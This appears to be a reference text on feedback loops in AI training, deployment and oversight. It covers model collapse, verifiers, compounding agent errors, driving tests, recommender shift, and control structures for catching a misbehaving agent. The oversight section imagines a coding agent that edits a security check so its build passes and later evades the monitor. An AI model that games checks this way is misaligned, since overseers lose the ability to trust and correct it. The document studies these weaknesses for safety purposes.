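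The difference makes sense if the effect of training on generated text depends on how much outside information the text contains. A rephrased page still contains what a person wrote, while a generated textbook contains mainly what the model had already learned. But Kang and colleagues did not train a second generation of models on the first generation's output, so their results can't show what happens when the loop repeats.

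### What a verifier adds, and where it leads

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it, and the filter can add information that the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the filter is imperfect.

Their model is a linear regression, y = xᵀθ* + noise, in which θ* is the list of true coefficients. Someone estimates it from a small set of real data, uses the estimate to generate synthetic pairs (x, y), and asks a verifier to accept or reject each pair. The verifier works from its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a pair if

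|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here σ_c allows for noise, and r sets how strict the verifier is. The verifier rejects more pairs when r is smaller. Its bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. The next estimate uses only the accepted pairs, and the cycle repeats.

The first estimate is off partly by chance because there was little real data. In a single round, filtering out implausible pairs removes some of this random error but also shifts the estimate towards θ_c. The round helps if it removes more random error than it adds in bias, and if enough pairs are accepted that their own noise hardly matters. A mediocre verifier can therefore improve a poor first estimate but worsen a good one.

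Over many rounds, however, Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to θ_c, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center", rather than to the truth. Each round shrinks the expected distance to θ_c by at least a constant factor, apart from noise that fades as the number of accepted pairs grows. Suppose the true value of a single coefficient is 10, the verifier's value is 11 and the first estimate is 9.4. If each round halves the distance to 11, the next estimates are 10.2, 10.6 and 10.8. The error falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in the first round, returns to 0.6 in the second and eventually approaches 1, so a developer who looked only at the first round would wrongly conclude that more rounds would help.

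The verifier is the sensor in this loop. As with the boiler and its bad thermometer, the loop removes random error but passes on the sensor's bias. Making the verifier stricter is rather like raising the gain, because in the theorem strictness changes how fast the estimate reaches θ_c but not where it ends up.

Yi and colleagues tested this on a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the best 10% of its own output, as scored by a second network, the verifier. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The best filtered run reached an FID of 21.17, against 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the images deteriorated badly. With weaker verifiers, they stopped improving early or got worse again.

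The strongest verifier had been trained on the 60,000 real images. The generator improved because information from those images reached it through the filter, and the loop did not create that information. In a second test, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, was retrained on its own news summaries. The filter kept the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting point but did not collapse.

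### When the scorer changes with the model

Yi and colleagues' verifier stays the same from round to round. Song and colleagues tested what happens when a code model judges its own output, which means the sensor changes along with the process it measures. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs, and the experimenters selected 5,000 of them using one of several review policies and trained the model on those. One policy had no review. Others used fixed external checks, such as whether a program compiles. In the self-review policies, the model scored its own programs. Most of the experiments used SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with further tests on three other model families.

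Every policy left the models below their starting scores on programming benchmarks. Self-review sometimes looked strong early on but then stopped filtering. In the clearest case, the model had to accept or reject each of its programs, and its acceptance scores rose while fewer of its programs were correct. This is damaging because if r(x, c) is the same for every program the model writes, it cancels out of the formula from the start of this section, so q equals p and the loop trains on the same mix of programs as it would without review.

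Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification, but their results also show that an external check is not enough. The fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but the programs still got worse at solving the tasks. A compiler checks whether a program is valid, and many valid programs don't do what the task requires. The checks were automatic substitutes for human review, so the experiment doesn't show how well human reviewers would have done.

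This probably explains most of the contrast with Yi and colleagues, whose filters improved their models. The summary filter compared each output with a human answer to the same task, whereas a compiler has no access to the intended answer. Both checks are fixed and external, but only the summary filter measures something close to what the developer wants.

### Loops through other models and through research

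A model's output can also return to it through another developer's model. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, give Orca, a language model trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, as an example of such a link. They represent each model as a point in a network and each flow of synthetic data as a weighted arrow, and examine whether a small disturbance in one model dies out or grows as it spreads.

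Suppose two models each train on their own real data and the other's synthetic data. If the first enlarges a disturbance by a factor of up to 1.5 and the second at least halves it, each full trip around the loop multiplies the disturbance by at most 0.75, so it dies out. A loop can be stable even if one model amplifies disturbances, or unstable even if one dampens them, so a developer can't judge the loop by examining one model. For larger networks, Wei and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees stability near an equilibrium, provided one exists. They also find that exchanging synthetic data makes the models more alike, so a stable network may still lose variety.

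Models that help with AI research close a wider loop, in which more than training text feeds into the next model. A model may write the code that trains its successor, choose or filter the data, and run experiments whose results guide the next design. The successor may then do this work better.

Whether such feedback sustains itself depends on its gain, the size of each improvement relative to the one before. If each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to yield another 0.8 times as large, the total approaches five times the first improvement. If the gain is above 1, the improvements keep growing until something else limits them, such as computing power or the time that experiments take.

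The share of the work that models do is a separate measure from this factor. If models write nearly all of a laboratory's code but researchers still wait as long for each experiment, progress may be hardly any faster. The scorer problem also applies here. If researchers keep whichever changes raise a benchmark score, that benchmark is the sensor for the whole loop, and faster research only brings the benchmark's errors into the models sooner.

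## The deployment loop, in which actions change later observations

The deployment loop runs while the model's weights stay fixed. A coding assistant that is fixing a bug goes through the same four steps on every turn:

1. The software around the model assembles the context c_t.
2. The model chooses an action a_t, such as an edit to a file, with probability π(a_t | c_t), where π is its policy.
3. The action changes the world, in this case the files on a disk.
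4. A result comes back, such as an error message. The software adds the action and the result to the context, which becomes c_(t+1).

The policy is the same on turn 50 as on turn 1. Only its input has changed, and the model's earlier actions produced part of that input.

A chatbot without any tools has this loop too. Suppose a user writes that a laptop won't charge, and the chatbot asks about the cable. The user checks the cable and replies, and the reply goes into the context. A question about the battery would have brought a different reply. The part of the world that the chatbot changes is the user, who may by now believe that the cable is at fault. (If a model reads back only its own text, writers disagree about whether the loop counts as closed.)

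*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's record from the world. The record is everything the agent can read, including its past actions and the receipts tools returned for them, so it is nearly the same as the context. The world is the state those actions produced, such as the rows in a database. Most actions change both, but nothing guarantees that the record describes the world correctly. If a tool returns a success message for a write that failed, the agent continues from a false record.

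### Why errors compound

A self-driving car may drift slightly from the centre of its lane, fail to steer back, and eventually leave the road. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how small errors accumulate. Developers often begin by training such a car to imitate recordings of expert drivers. Experts seldom drift towards the edge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The deployment loop then causes distribution shift, because the car's own error takes it into a situation that was rare in training, where another error is more likely.

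Suppose the imitator departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the expert would also meet. In the worst case, its first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the task, and every step it spends lost costs one unit. It makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up from t = 1 to t = T gives

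expected loss = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) ≤ min(T, εT²).

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to explain a bound that it credits to Ross and Bagnell. The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to go wrong and leaves more steps to lose after a mistake. The table shows the sum for ε = 0.1%.

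| Steps in the task, T | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Steps lost if the first mistake is never undone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by 10 in the middle column and by about 90 in the last. By 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, because the loss can't exceed the total number of steps in the task.

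Most mistakes are easier to recover from than the last column implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures this with a recoverability parameter μ, the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. A small drift on a wide road adds almost no loss, whereas driving off a bridge adds loss for the rest of the trip. If μ is small and the learner can ask the expert what to do in the situations its own actions lead to, as in the DAgger algorithm, the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

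Asking the expert doesn't always help, though. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner there is some task with an expected loss on the order of |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of practice episodes. In a situation that never came up in practice, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action would lead. For a learner that knows in advance where each action leads, for example from an accurate simulator, they give an algorithm that replaces T² with T^(3/2).

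### When the quadratic growth does not arise

Foster and colleagues show that even a learner with only recordings can avoid the quadratic growth under certain conditions. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, and the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step instead of learning a separate rule for each. It must train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models normally train with this loss.

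The older argument multiplies the mistakes per step by the number of steps that might follow. The newer one bounds p, the probability that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a task. Since the imitator can lose at most T in a task of T steps, its expected loss is at most pT. With n recordings and a set Π of candidate policies, p is on the order of log|Π|/n, which does not depend on T. If p is 1%, the imitator loses at most 1 step on average in a 100-step task, or 10 in a 1,000-step task.

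If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their lower bound in this setting, so the two results are compatible.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The imitator's loss, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with task length. Experiments on text generation gave broadly the same result, though less clearly.

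This is less reassuring for a chatbot than for the robot. People continue the same text in different ways, so the "expert" that a language model copies is not deterministic. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless something like recoverability holds. They also think imitation from recordings is probably unstable in some practical cases.

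*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measures compounding in a model that generates the kind of messages traders send to a financial market. It compares real message streams with streams that the model continued from its own output. The statistical difference between them was 3.1 times as large for the last 25 messages as for the first 25. Further training reduced the excess accumulated over 500 messages by 26%, so the rate of compounding depends partly on how developers train the model.

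### Errors in the context that lead to more errors

If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing T steps without a mistake is p^T. At 99% accuracy this chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. They then show that language models' accuracy does not stay constant.

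Their task is easy by design. The model receives a list that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost every model they tested was nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in their main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

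The decline might have come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, making a chosen share of the totals wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Even with no planted errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, so length caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors **self-conditioning**. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

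Larger models coped better with long histories but not with planted errors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the number of errors increased.

Sinha and colleagues call the effect a "negative feedback loop", meaning a harmful one. Control engineers would call it positive feedback, because errors lead to more errors. Its severity depends on the gain. Suppose a model errs on 2% of turns after a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in its history adds half a point to that rate. Its error rate then settles at 4%, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If each point adds 0.9 points instead, the rate settles at 20%.

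"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected. The Qwen3 models with thinking on had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning may have made these models better at pursuing the task and less inclined to continue the pattern in the text. The second is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning the experimenters inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Reasoning alone was not enough, since ordinary models prompted to think step by step still deteriorated.

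Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped, but this only works if those turns contain everything the task needs. Asking a model to check its previous total on every turn gave mixed results. The checks used up the context, and the models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

These results all come from 2025 models on an artificial task. For more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed attempts at three benchmarks for AI agents. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They caution that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such tasks are correct.

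### Errors that persist, and information that corrects them

An early mistake can also make the final answer wrong without making any later step less accurate. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave a filter out of a database query, or pick the wrong ID, and then reuse the result as if it were correct.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up to Sinha and colleagues' experiment, isolates this kind of error. Serval had Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, process a ledger of 400 records with thinking switched off. For each record the model wrote several things, including a running count, and its answers went back into its context. The count was correct in all 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's answers partway through so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number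 and still added one each time, so the count stayed 10 too high.

In another 20 runs, a reminder with the correct count came before every later record, and the model returned to the right number within two steps each time. The reminder worked as a sensor that reported the true count, because a program outside the loop supplied it. Serval repeated the reminder at every step, so the experiment does not show that a single reminder would be enough.

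However, two kinds of text added to the context caused counting errors in every run: a block of irrelevant text before each record, and a list of the codes that had already appeared. The list did help the model somewhat with another part of the task, spotting duplicates.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when software removes a mistake from an agent's history, a possible remedy for self-conditioning, but the mistake remains in the world. In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. They saved 319 points at which an agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the agent's history, left the grid unchanged, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured how many of the next few unsolved squares ended up correct.

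The models got 66% of these squares right when a note pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when they got an uninformative note of the same length. When the experimenters instead rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, the share fell to 44%, from 50% with the original record, even though the rewritten record also showed the correct value. The rewritten record may have made the square look finished, so the models did not go back to it. But the two edits differed in other ways too. For instance, the note came as a user's message, and models may pay more attention to those.

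In the second experiment, agents worked with everyday apps, and the experimenters varied whether a database write had taken place as well as the receipt for it. The agents completed more tasks when the receipt was accurate. When the write had not taken place, they completed 45% of tasks with an accurate failure receipt and 28% with a false success receipt. When it had, they completed 49% with an accurate success receipt and 38% with a false failure receipt.

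A receipt can correctly confirm that an agent entered a value even when the value is wrong. In the runs that supplied the saved grids, agents declared the task done 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed. Outside feedback matters for self-correction for the same reason. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that results look better when agents correct themselves with external checks than when they rely on their own judgment. It also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which unaided self-correction is especially bad at correcting.

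### Open-loop and closed-loop tests of driving

A car on the road always drives in a closed loop, but a test of a driving model can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded drive and outputs where the car should go next, but the recording continues along the human driver's route regardless. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the model directs and gives the model the resulting view.

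Open-loop tests are fast and easy to repeat. Traditional ones measure the distance between the model's proposed path and the human's, which is a poor guide to how well the model drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this distance with closed-loop scores for seven planners, the programs that choose a car's path. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, though the values in its own table give about −0.14. A perfect predictor would give −1, since a smaller distance should go with better driving. The paper also cites earlier work in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

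NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, scores a four-second plan by what would happen if the car followed it:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP)/12.

NC is the score for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A collision or a departure from the drivable area can reduce the overall score to zero. The closed-loop test in the comparison, Bench2Drive, runs planners on 220 short routes in a simulator. Its driving score is the share of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle.

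Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published results on both tests, and the rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.90. This is much better than for the distance measure, but with only eight planners, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

The individual parts of the NAVSIM score predicted closed-loop driving less well than the full score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which leaves little to rank them by, so the lower correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less. The collision correlation also depends heavily on one planner, SafeDrive, and rises to about 0.67 without it.

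SafeDrive is the clearest case of a ranking inversion. It had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM overall, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for driving slowly and running out of time. That explanation is incomplete, because the scoring rules behind this comparison, as they describe them, record slow driving separately and relax the time limit. Caution may still have hurt SafeDrive by leaving it stuck in traffic. The result could also be due to chance, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

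The two kinds of test can also disagree for more general reasons. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that an open-loop test scores the model in situations the expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations it reached itself. The open-loop test therefore never requires the model to recover from its own mistakes. It also misses consequences that appear only after the test ends. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds this might lower its progress score by about 2%, but on a full route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red one and fall further behind.

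Other drivers are also part of the loop. If a planner cuts in front of another car in NAVSIM, that car keeps to its recorded path, and the manoeuvre may look safe. In Bench2Drive, the other car may brake or swerve, which creates new dangers. A timid planner can also look good on the open-loop test, because it never has to find a gap in traffic that responds to it.

Some of the disagreement comes from problems with the tests. Guan and colleagues note that an open-loop test may penalise a safe path because the human chose another. A closed-loop result depends on how the simulator behaves and how the software turns a planned path into steering and braking. Open-loop tests can still be informative within narrower limits. Wang and colleagues cite research at the self-driving car company Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of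 models, but not across different designs.

A test can close only part of the loop. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test built from recordings of 15 real intersections. The car's actions change its position and view, but the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. Yu and colleagues call this a simplified closed-loop protocol. They chose it because simulating reactions from so many vehicles would take a lot of resources and the available models of those reactions are unreliable. Doing well on this test shows that a planner can cope with its own steering errors, but not that it can cope with other drivers' reactions.

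*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) made the same comparison for language models, running nine of them through 36-turn dialogues with either their own earlier answers or the correct ones in the context. Under light prompts, the models' answers were about equally similar to the reference answers in both conditions. Under one overly detailed prompt, the models running on their own answers deteriorated within the first ten turns and never recovered, while those given correct histories stayed steady. A test that always supplied the correct history would have missed this failure.

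### How a system changes its own later users

The exogenous feedback that Gilbert and colleagues describe is mostly a deployment loop too slow to observe in a single conversation or drive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already coined the term **auto-induced distributional shift** for a change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, as when a news recommender drives away some of its readers.

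Suppose a recommender predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for 500 of its users and 60% of the time for another 500, so its average accuracy is 75%. If half of the less predictable group leave because they dislike what it shows them, the average rises to 80%. A developer who watched only the average would think the recommender had improved, even though its weights haven't changed and its predictions are no more accurate for any user.

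In this example the users who remain are the same as before, and only the mix has changed. A recommender may also change what a given person wants to read. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a false news story find it more believable afterwards, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories. Similarly, if an investor's program publicly predicts that an asset will gain value, people may buy it and make the prediction come true.

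A system can change its own later inputs without doing harm. A collision warning that works well makes drivers brake, so the collisions it predicted don't happen, which is what its designers wanted.

A system with fixed weights can cause a shift without tending to seek one. Whether it acquires that tendency depends on how developers trained it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a program that had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best guess for the current step was zero for both. But if the program guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict on the next step, so a worse guess now could reduce later errors.

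Ordinary training did not teach learners to make their task easier, because each update depended only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This method compares learners after their predictions have had time to change the task, and it often favoured those that made the task easier. The goal throughout was still to make accurate predictions.

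They found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They had built drift into the simulation, so the result concerns how training can increase drift, not how often it happens on real platforms. They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked on the number-guessing task but not in the recommender simulation.

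Real recommenders affect the data that developers use to test them. Felekis, O'Riordan and Corcoll (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, note that the logs depend on what the deployed system showed and what the platform filtered out. A new recommender has to rank many items that the old one seldom displayed, so its score on the logs doesn't reliably predict how it will perform with users. Testing on logs is open-loop, like scoring a planner on recorded drives, except that an earlier recommender helped determine what was recorded.

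## The oversight loop, in which judgments lead to correction

A coding agent keeps failing a security check, so it edits the check until the build passes. An overseer who wants to correct this has to go through five steps:

1. Evidence reaches the overseer. A monitoring program flags the session and a reviewer opens it.
2. The overseer judges the evidence against a standard, such as a company rule that only the security team may edit those checks.
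3. The overseer chooses a correction. The reviewer decides to restore the check and remove the agent's permission to write to that folder.
4. The correction takes effect. An engineer changes the permission for every running copy of the agent.
5. The overseer finds out whether it worked. The reviewer reads later sessions to see whether the agent now leaves the checks alone.

The last step usually relies on the same monitor as the first. If the agent gets around the checks in a new way that the monitor doesn't recognise, the reviewer sees no more flags and concludes that the correction worked.

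Developers publish little about this step. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used safety frameworks, risk reports and laws to reconstruct how a typical AI developer oversees the coding agents its own staff use. They quote a risk report in which Anthropic says it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models.

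### What a correction can change

A correction can act on four things, which differ in how quickly an overseer can change them and in how much they leave as it was:

- **One action.** The overseer blocks it, postpones it or passes it to someone else to decide. The agent may try the same thing a minute later.
- **The running system.** The overseer pauses it, shuts it down or switches to a weaker model that people trust more. A restarted copy has the same instructions and weights, so it may repeat the mistake.
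- **Its rules or permissions.** The overseer rewrites the instructions, tightens a filter or withdraws access. This affects later runs too, but only in cases that the new rule covers.
- **Its weights.** The developer retrains the model, perhaps with the overseer's judgments as rewards. This can change behaviour in situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but it is slow and may change other behaviour as well.

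None of these undoes damage the agent has already done. In describing incident response, Carlucci and colleagues list reversing the consequences separately from security patches and changes to training. They also list research and public communication, which change the system only if someone acts on them.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, argue for making many corrections in the rules and leaving the model's weights unchanged. In one of their examples, a hospital assistant drafts replies to patients, and a separate component, the Safety Oracle, scores each draft's safety and the uncertainty of that score. An enforcement layer then lets the reply through, blocks it, or, if the uncertainty is too high, stops and asks for a review. If reviewers find that the assistant gives unsupported advice about medication, they patch the safety checks. They test the patch for side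 effects, release it in stages under a version number, and can withdraw it if it causes problems.

Such a patch is much cheaper than retraining and easier to inspect and reverse. But the assistant is as likely as before to write the bad advice, so the patients' safety depends on the filter recognising that advice however it is worded. A patch also takes time to reach every copy of the system, and until then some copies run on the old rules.

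### Why a log does not close the loop

If the monitoring program only logs the edited security check, the oversight loop stays open, just as a new entry in a Reward Report's changelog does not by itself change the chatbot. To close the loop, someone has to read the log and be able to act on it.

Policy documents often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control means measures that act on the system before or during its operation, such as a sandbox, a hard limit or a shutdown. Oversight either works through policy and management or happens after the event, as with audits and accident reports. They argue that oversight can prevent a failure only when combined with control. For example, an anomaly detector can alert an operator, but the operator also needs a way to stop the machine.

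The oversight loop as defined in this reference therefore includes some of what Manheim and Homewood call control. The boundary between oversight and control also depends on how one describes the system. In their example, an automated production line has a human inspector at the end. One can describe it as a machine with oversight, or as a single system with a human controller inside it. They leave that choice to management but want the method of supervision stated clearly either way.

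Manheim and Homewood still see value in oversight that comes too late to stop a failure. It gives managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand, helps a firm avoid repeating a mistake and warns other firms. These loops are slow and depend on people, and they close only if someone changes a design, a budget or a rule.

Correction depends on detecting the failure. An audit of past errors works only if the auditors can tell from the log what happened. Manheim and Homewood note that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips, but not for failing to understand what is needed to find a given type of failure.

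For cases without a better measure, they suggest multiplying three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation.

According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reports that its monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. As an invented example, suppose that such a monitor flags half of the harmful sessions it covers, and that staff repair 80% of the flagged ones in time. Then only about 40% of harmful sessions (0.999 × 0.5 × 0.8) are repaired in time, so even near-total coverage can leave most problems uncorrected.

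### Using a control structure to locate the break

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find where a loop like this fails. STPA treats an organisation as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which sends commands down and receives feedback from below. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains the underlying idea that a system is safe while its controllers keep it within certain limits. An accident therefore means that control was lost somewhere, even if no component broke.

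Carlucci and colleagues apply STPA to a developer's internal coding agent. They place a safety and security team at the top, with a software engineer and the agent below it and the company's code at the bottom. People control the agent, which in turn controls the code. Each controller has a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. An engineer who believes that the agent is working in a sandbox when it has access to the live system may give a command that is sensible only in a sandbox.

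STPA takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. For an order to stop the agent, there are four possibilities:

- Nobody gives the order when it is needed.
- Someone gives it when stopping does harm, for example halfway through moving a database.
- The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence.
- The stop ends too soon or lasts too long, for example if the agent restarts before anyone has removed its access.

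The analyst then looks for the cause by asking four questions, which correspond roughly to the steps of the loop:

| Question | If the answer is yes, the likely break is in |
|---|---|
| Did the overseer have correct feedback and still choose badly? | the standard, the judgment or the decision procedure |
| Was the feedback wrong, late or missing? | the evidence |
| Did the overseer give the right order, but it never reached the system? | the route to the system |
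| Did the order arrive, but the system did not respond as expected? | the system's response |

Carlucci and colleagues consider a stop order that arrives after the agent has already produced something dangerous. The signal may have been stuck in a queue on its way to the safety team, or there may have been a procedural delay, in which the team saw the problem in time but the organisation took too long to approve the order. A faster monitor would fix the queue but wouldn't help if three managers still had to approve the order.

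They also looked for missing parts in what developers have published, using a related method for analysing early designs. The documents describe a power to pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops, but don't identify who holds that power or what feedback would prompt its use. The documents do name an officer who can approve temporary deployment before an audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the published structure gives someone authority to widen deployment but gives nobody authority to narrow it. This is slightly too strong, because their own table also lists this officer's power to restrict the scope of deployment when deciding whether to scale up. The gap mainly concerns pausing a model already in use.

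These are gaps in the public record, and a company may well have filled them internally. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and used a language model to suggest many of the failure scenarios, so they present their results as candidates for a developer to check.

They also found that controls can weaken without breaking. If a developer sets its monitoring thresholds for one model and then replaces that model with a more capable one, every part of the loop still works as designed, but the thresholds are wrong for the new model.

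### Adjusting caution after each violation

An overseer also has to decide how strict to be. If every action needs approval, the agent is of little use, and if none does, the overseer can't prevent anything. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a rule that adjusts the strictness after every step. With λ for the level of caution, the rule is

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α).

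The loss is 1 if the overseer recorded a violation at step t, 0 if the step was clean, and can fall in between for partial failures. The target α is the average loss the overseer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Lekeufack and colleagues mostly use λ for boldness, which reverses the sign, but in their robot experiment λ stands for caution.

Suppose λ sets how risky an action must look before the agent needs a person's approval, and a higher λ means that less risky actions need approval too. If α = 0.05 and η = 0.5, a recorded violation raises λ by 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and a clean step lowers it by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so 19 clean steps cancel one violation. If exactly one step in every 20 is a violation, λ ends each 20-step cycle where it started. If violations are more frequent, λ rises.

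The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After t steps,

average loss = α + (λ(t+1) − λ(1))/(ηt).

If caution can't rise beyond some fixed level, the last term shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the average loss ends up at α or below. Lekeufack and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the decisions are "eventually safe". This means that there is a level of caution, λ_safe, such that if the system stays at or above it for K steps, its average loss over those steps is no more than α. Provided that caution doesn't start far above λ_safe, the average loss over the first t steps is at most

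α + ((λ_safe − λ(1))/η + K)/t, for t of at least K.

With a starting caution of 0, λ_safe = 3 and K = 1, the violation rate over the first t steps is at most 5% plus 7/t. That limit is 12% over the first 100 steps, 5.7% over the first 1,000 and 5.07% over the first 10,000.

This result is unusual because it assumes nothing about how situations arise. They may change over time, or an adversary may choose them. The rule also doesn't need an accurate model of the agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this rule to adjust how strongly the concerns of weaker overseers restrict a more capable AI agent.

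The assumption of eventual safety is easy to meet if the most cautious option is to do nothing and doing nothing is harmless, as in many coding tasks. But a car on a motorway can't become safe by stopping abruptly, and even a careful robot may need several steps to move out of someone's way, which is why the theorem allows K to be more than 1.

The guarantee also covers only the average loss. A deleted database and a badly named file count the same unless the overseer gives them different losses. In one experiment, Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing an area full of pedestrians, with a rule that adjusted its caution to keep a certain average distance from them. The robot avoided collisions when η was large enough for it to adapt quickly, but hit people when η was close to zero. A robot can keep an average distance of two metres and still hit someone, because longer distances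 at other times raise the average.

A long clean record can also become a problem. After 1,000 clean steps, the example rule has lowered caution by 25, and it would take 53 violations in a row to restore it. The overall violation rate would then still be only about 5%. A minimum level of caution would prevent such a large drop, and the bound would still hold because a minimum can only make the system more cautious.

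The most serious limitation for oversight is that the loss must be the true one. According to *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024), the decision-maker must be able to observe the truth after acting, if only with a delay. An overseer records only the violations that someone detects. If half are detected, a recorded rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%, and if a tenth are detected, the true rate is 50%. A missed violation counts as a clean step, so caution falls by 0.025 when it should rise by 0.475.

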